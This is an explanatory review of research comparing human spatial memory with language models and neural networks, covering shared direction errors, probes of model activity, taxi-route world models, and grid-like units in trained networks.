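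Kappa also doesn't reflect which wrong answers the person and the model gave. If a person puts Reno north-east of San Diego and a model puts it south-west, kappa counts this as agreement because both are wrong. A tester should therefore look separately at the questions that both missed. The example has 20 of these. If each had three equally likely wrong options, the woman and the model would choose the same wrong answer on about seven of them by chance. Choosing the same one on 18 would be much stronger evidence of a shared error than the kappa is.

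Some questions have no correct answer, such as how to describe a walk through the scene in a photograph. Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text*, therefore measured how far a model's description was from people's, relative to how much people's descriptions differed from each other. They compared 18 vision-language models with more than 2,000 people on 15 tasks. The models came close to people on general knowledge, such as naming the type of scene. They were least like people on tasks about what someone could do in the scene, such as telling a blind person how to walk through it. Giving the models explicit spatial information did not close the gap.

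### What a shared error proves

A model that puts Reno to the north-east may be inferring the direction from the positions of the two states, as people seem to do. It may also have learned the mistake from text whose writer made that inference, or it may link Nevada with "east of California" without using the position of either city. All three processes produce the same answer, so the answer alone is weak evidence that the model organises its knowledge as people do.

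A shared error is better evidence when other processes would be unlikely to produce it. The woman's estimate of 450 metres is such an error, because a model could not have copied it from a website. For the region error, a tester could use invented maps, as Stevens and Coupe did with people. The tester would show a model a map of two imaginary states, remove the map, and ask for the direction between two cities, then repeat the test after moving the border but not the cities. If the model's answer changed with the border, it would be using the regions. Mistakes memorised from text about real cities could not explain that result.

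The absence of an error is just as hard to interpret. GPT-4.1 stopped making the region error when it received coordinates, but most people would also stop making it if they had an atlas. A model that correctly places Reno west of San Diego may store every city's position separately, or it may organise cities by state and store Reno as an exception. The question may also be in its training data, since it is the standard example in psychology.

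### When human errors are useful

An architect who wants to predict where hospital visitors will get lost needs to know how many people will make each mistake, not just which mistake is most common. *Large Language Models for Understanding Spatial Experience* (Lin, 2026) shows why current models may be poor at predicting those numbers. In an earlier survey, 232 people had said whether each of 67 cities was in "Central Ohio", a region with no official boundary. Lin asked several models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same question 232 times.

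Overall, the models classified the cities much as people did, with agreement above 0.8 on measures that run from 0 to 1. But each model gave nearly the same answers every time, while people disagreed even about cities that seem clearly inside or outside the region. Telling a model to answer as a newcomer or a long-term resident made no noticeable difference. Lin concludes that language models can't yet reliably replace human participants in spatial research. For example, the architect couldn't use a simulated crowd to decide how many signs to put up if everyone in it took the same corridor.

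Models can also make harmful errors that people don't make. In a second study, Lin compared GPT-4o's boundaries for Chicago neighbourhoods with boundaries that residents had drawn. The model's boundaries were less likely to include areas with few residents or with larger non-White and Hispanic populations. A city that used them to plan services could overlook people whom their neighbours would have included.

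Human errors would only make navigation apps and delivery robots worse, and the architect's software could keep them in a separate model of visitors' mistakes. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, used a separate model in this way to predict which types of rock people would confuse. They had GPT-4o and other models rate how similar pairs of rocks looked, then fed the ratings into a mathematical model of how people sort things into categories. Its predictions were more accurate with GPT-4o's ratings than with people's own, probably because most pairs had only one or two human ratings. Sorting rocks is very different from finding a hospital ward, so a model of lost visitors would need its own test against people.

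## Evidence from inside brains and networks

A person and a language model can put Reno in the same wrong place for different reasons, and their answers rarely reveal those reasons. Researchers therefore also study the activity of brain cells and of the units in a neural network. Even if they can read a town's layout from that activity, the person or machine may not use that layout to navigate. A machine that does use it may still work quite differently from a brain.

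### Place cells and grid cells

John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky discovered place cells in 1971 by recording single cells in the hippocampus of freely moving rats. If the woman from the earlier examples had a place cell for the bakery, it would fire when she stood there. O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel developed the finding into a theory in their 1978 book *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map*, proposing that the hippocampus holds an allocentric map. *The Keyhole Effect* (2026), a paper on the design of chat interfaces, describes the map in their theory as an "absolute, nonegocentric spatial framework" for the positions of landmarks and goals.

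Grid cells, which Hafting and colleagues described in 2005, are in the entorhinal cortex, which sends input to the hippocampus. A grid cell fires when the animal is at any of many spots arranged in a regular triangular pattern across the floor. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) explains that these cells come in groups called modules. Cells in the same module share a pattern, shifted by different amounts, and the spacing of the pattern differs between modules.

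A straight path shows why this is useful. Suppose one module has three cells that fire in turn, one per metre, so its pattern repeats every 3 metres. Another has four cells and repeats every 4 metres. At 7 metres, the two modules are at 1 and 3, the remainders when 7 is divided by 3 and 4. Each whole number of metres from 0 to 11 gives a different pair, so the seven cells can identify 12 positions. A code with one place cell per position would need 12 cells.

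A step forward moves each module on by one cell, wherever the animal is. This makes it easy to keep a running tally of movements, which neuroscientists call path integration. The modules can also give the distance and direction from one place to another. Both modules are at 2 when the animal is 2 metres along the path, and they are at 1 and 3 when it is at 7 metres. Subtracting the first pair from the second gives −1 and 1, and −1 is the same as 2 in a module that repeats every three steps. The only move that matches 2 and 1 and stays on the path is 5 metres forward, which is the correct distance.

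There is good evidence that animals use grid cells for path integration. Dorrell and Whittington cite an experiment by Gil and colleagues, who removed one type of receptor from the region around the entorhinal cortex. This disrupted the grid cells but spared other cells with spatial firing patterns, and the animals became worse at path integration.

Researchers have also studied place and grid cells in people. Brain scanners cannot pick out single cells, so researchers look for signs of them in the combined activity of many. The triangular pattern of grid cells has six main directions, 60 degrees apart, so the signal should rise and fall six times as the direction of travel goes through a full circle. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) describes an experiment that found this sixfold signal in people who were not navigating. They had learned how competent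 and popular some fictional characters were, and the "direction of travel" was the direction of the line from one character to another on a chart of the two qualities. The brain may therefore use a similar code for places and other kinds of knowledge, though a sixfold signal is only indirect evidence of grid cells.

### Why the cells don't settle the dispute over maps and graphs

Place cells are compatible with either a single consistent map or a cognitive graph. The woman has to know that she is at the bakery in both cases, and the cell that fires there could mark a point on a map or a junction in a network.

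Grid cells provide distances and directions, but a labelled graph needs these as much as a map does, so grid cells aren't clear evidence for a map. They could measure each street separately, and the measurements wouldn't have to agree across the whole town. People in the wormhole maze seem to have measured this way, restarting their tally of distance and direction whenever they recognised a landmark.

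Place cells' preferred spots also rearrange when an animal moves to another environment, a process called remapping (Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues, 2023, *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells...*). Researchers take this to mean that the hippocampus switches between maps. That fits with people having a good map of each of several places, but it leaves open whether they can relate all those places in one frame. Recording people's brain activity in the wormhole maze and comparing it with their contradictory shortcuts would help answer this.

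Patients with damage to the hippocampus do badly on the Four Mountains Test, so people need this region to remember a layout in at least some tasks. This result doesn't show what form the memory takes. Guest and Martin object to the idea of a cognitive map in the brain because it resembles a homunculus, a miniature person inside the skull who does the thinking. A map explains nothing unless something reads it. The objection is less serious if researchers can show how later steps use the cells' activity, as the experiment by Gil and colleagues begins to do.

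### Reading positions from a language model

In a network, researchers can record every unit. The usual way to look for a map is to fit a simple function, called a probe, that predicts a position from the units' activity:

predicted position = Wh + b

Here h is the list of activities, and W and b are numbers that the researchers choose to minimize the probe's errors on some of the places. They then test the probe on other places. If it works there, the activity contains information about position.

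Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, did this with three sizes of Llama 2. They gave the models place names and tried to read off latitude and longitude with a probe. The table shows the results for the largest model. R² is the share of the variation in position that the probe explained. For each place, the rank error is the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Lower is better, and guessing gives 0.5.

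| Places | Number of names | R² | Rank error | Rank error when a whole area was left out of the fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| United States | 29,997 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| New York City | 19,838 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.43 |

The last column addresses a problem with probes. If the model stored only the country of each place, a probe could still learn Norway's latitude from other Norwegian towns and put Oslo in roughly the right position. The geography would then be in the probe, not the model. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore fitted probes with one country, state or borough missing. The errors rose, but for countries and states they stayed well below those from guessing. For New York's boroughs, the probe did little better than guessing. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this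 weak evidence that the model had learned positions, since it could instead have stored regions that don't follow national borders.

To test whether a model used this information, they silenced single units in the smallest version of Llama 2 and looked for the words it then predicted worst. One unit mattered most for predicting towns' climate categories, and another mattered for predicting the word "Europe" in sentences such as one about Mount Etna. These units evidently affected what the model wrote about geography, but it can name a continent or a climate without using a map.

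### Good directions and an impossible map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether a network that gives good directions must have learned the street map. They took the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between intersections, written as compass directions. They then trained three networks to predict the next direction, without giving them a map. One was trained on shortest routes, one on routes that were shortest after small random changes to the street lengths, and one on random walks.

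All three networks did very well by the usual measures. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and the first network found the shortest route 97% of the time. A probe could identify the current intersection from each network's activity in more than 90% of cases.

Vafa and colleagues point out that checking for legal moves is a poor test of what a network has learned. In a version of the game Connect Four with columns 1,000 discs high, a program that always chose a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions without tracking the board. They therefore compared routes that ended at the same place. The woman can reach the park through the bakery or the bookshop, but the same streets lead out of the park either way. A network that has learned the map should allow the same continuations after both routes.

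In the next table, the "same-place score" measures how often the networks did this. The remaining columns show how many routes were valid when the testers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with another random legal turn.

| Training | Intersection decoded | Same-place score | No detours | 1% of turns changed | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 91% | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
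| Shortest routes with altered street lengths | 92% | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Detours exposed the weakness because they took the networks off the routes used in training. A network trained on shortest routes had few examples of recovering from a wrong turn, and without a map it couldn't find a new route. Tolman likewise blocked the trained path in his maze to take rats off the route they had learned.

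Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that the third network's routes implied. Their program used real streets and added new ones only when a route required them. Some streets on the resulting map ran in directions that contradicted their labels, and others would have needed flyovers. Occasional slips do not explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the reconstructed map stayed much closer to the real one.

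Yet this network coped best with detours, so a network can have an impossible map and still find its way. The wormhole maze showed that people can too. The same-place score is a more serious problem than the impossible map, because even a cognitive graph gives each junction one set of streets, whichever route the traveller took to reach it. The best network failed the same-place test about half the time.

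### A map built from a random walk

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at how training affects what a network learns. They trained small GPT-2 models, with 124 million parameters and 12 layers, on a million four-by-four grids of places. The places in each grid had new two-letter names, so the models could not memorise a map as the taxi networks could, and had to work out each layout from the walk they were given.

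The "foraging" model learned to predict the next step in 120-step random walks. A second model received a walk that visited each of the 16 places once, and had to give the shortest path between two of them. The researchers then trained a copy of the second model further on the same task, using shorter random walks.

The foraging model was correct about 98% of the time on larger, five-by-five grids. The second model was perfect on the kind of problem it had trained on, but it got only 3.6% of straight paths across the larger grid right, and none when the walk had a different length. The retrained copy scored 42% on the larger grid.

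A probe could read a place's coordinates from the foraging model's activity with an R² of 0.15 in the first layer and 0.93 in the eighth. The directions in the activity that represented east–west and north–south were almost exactly at right angles, as on a map with one coordinate system. In the last layers, places with the same possible moves lay close together instead. The four corners formed separate groups, and the central places merged into one. The second model represented places on opposite sides of the grid's middle line almost identically, which apparently worked for its training walks but not for other problems.

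Baumgartner and colleagues then tested how the models used the text they were given. Suppose a walk goes north from home to the bakery, east to the park, south to the bookshop and then west. The next place must be home, although the walk has never gone directly there from the bookshop. The researchers gave the foraging model loops like this and, at one layer, erased its activity for every direction except the last, leaving the activity for the place names intact.

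On loops of four to 12 steps, the model almost always failed when the researchers erased the directions in the early layers, but was always right when they erased them from the eighth layer on. By then, the model had already moved the information it needed out of the directions. The models trained on shortest paths recovered only gradually across the layers, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they still depended on the list of directions. This comparison is less direct because those models did a different task.

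In another test, the researchers copied the first layer's output for a direction such as "north" from one walk and used it to replace the output for "east" in another. In 97% of trials, the model went north from its position in the second walk. The first layer therefore produces something like a general instruction to move in a certain direction, and this instruction affects the answer.

These experiments show more than a probe could alone, but they do not quite show that the model uses its coordinates to navigate. The coordinates are clearest in the eighth layer, but by then the model might already have worked out the answer. A loop is also an easy case, because the moves cancel out and a running tally is enough to recognise the starting point. A better test would be to shift the bookshop's coordinates one step east in the model's activity. If the model then gave directions to the new position,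 the coordinates would have to be part of how it finds its way.

Both this study and the taxi study found more knowledge of layout in networks trained on random walks. Exploration may well explain this, since a random walk shows what lies off the best route. But the networks also differed in how much they had to learn from. Vafa and colleagues trained the random-walk network on 91 million routes and the shortest-route network on 2.9 million. The foraging model had to predict each entire walk, while the shortest-path models learned only from the short answers.

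### Do networks grow grid cells?

Some researchers have looked in networks for the patterns that neuroscientists found in brains. In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018), Banino, Barry and colleagues trained a network to track its position in a simulated square room from its speed and turns. By their scoring, 129 of the network's 512 units had the triangular pattern of grid cells. The pattern appeared only when the training included a restriction such as switching off half the units at random.

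Banino and colleagues then put the network into an agent that had to find a hidden goal. When the agent reached the goal, it stored the activity of these units and later compared it with their activity at its current position. When the researchers replaced the stored activity with that of another spot, the agent went straight to that spot and circled it. This shows that the agent used the code for position. The grid study by Baumgartner and colleagues lacked this kind of intervention. Silencing the most grid-like units also impaired the agent's performance more than silencing others. In a version of the sunburst maze, the agent took the direct route as soon as a door opened.

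It is less clear whether such units tell us anything about brains. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 networks to track their position. Most learned to do it, but few developed grid-like units, even though the researchers counted any network with at least one such unit.

Whether grid-like units appeared depended on how the network had to report its position. They did not appear when it gave coordinates, or when each output unit responded most strongly at one spot and less further away. They appeared when the response also dipped below its normal level in a ring around the spot, but only for certain shapes of dip. Real place cells have no such ring. The width of the response also set the spacing of the grid, and the networks almost always produced one grid module, while a rat has several. Schaeffer and colleagues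 conclude that programmers built the pattern in through these choices.

In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues argue that the triangular pattern follows mathematically when units cannot have negative activity and the output has the right form. They also argue that trained networks match brain recordings better than hand-designed models do. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) reply that the pattern almost never appears unless researchers insert it separately.

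Dorrell and Whittington take a middle position. They think the narrow settings matter little, because the brain could have them, but they are more troubled by the unrealistic outputs. Still, they find that networks reliably develop grid cells when they have to track movement, distinguish positions, and keep activity low and never negative, though it is not yet clear exactly which conditions are necessary.

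The number of grid cells counted also depends partly on the definition used. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, a newer network had 58 grid-like units by the usual threshold and 542 by a looser one. Ten repeats of the training gave an average of 30 grid-like units, with a standard deviation of 19.

A unit can look like a grid cell and still contribute little to navigation. Schøyen and colleagues removed units from a trained network of 4,096. Removing the most grid-like units impaired its position tracking about as much as removing units at random. Removing a different set, most of which fired in parallel stripes, impaired tracking far more. This finding need not contradict the result of Banino and colleagues, who silenced units in an agent's memory of its goal, not in the part that tracked its position. But it does suggest that the network tracked position in another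 way. In the brain, cells that respond to both grid position and direction of movement seem to shift the grid cells' activity as the animal moves. According to Dorrell and Whittington, no network trained to track position has been shown to do this.

### A simulated brain on a virtual beach

Grid cells are best known from rodents, so even a network that reproduced them perfectly would still need to be compared with people. Simone, Steffen and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic map learning and externalization in an embodied neural agent*, compared a simulated agent with people who had searched for objects on a beach in virtual reality and later pointed to where they remembered them. The agent has vision, memory, legs and an arm for pointing, and its units communicate in brief pulses, as neurons do. It tracks its position while building a map of what is where, using a method from the same laboratory's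 earlier paper, *Exploiting semantic information in a spiking neural SLAM system* (Dumont, Furlong and colleagues, 2023).

The agent reproduced two findings from the human data. It pointed more accurately when its confidence was higher, and its recall varied with the strength of electrical activity in its model of the hippocampus, as people's recall did with activity in the left hippocampus. The agent learns, remembers and points as the participants did, so the comparison is closer than one between a language model's coordinates and a person's sketch.

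Both findings, however, fit more than one kind of memory. A memory organised as a graph could also give more accurate answers when confidence is higher, and so could an ordinary table of coordinates with some noise added. To test whether the agent's map takes the same form as people's, researchers could have the agent and people learn the same beach, then compare the direction as well as the size of their pointing errors. They could also put a wormhole in the beach and see whether the agent, like the people in the hedge maze, points in directions that can't all fit on a single map.
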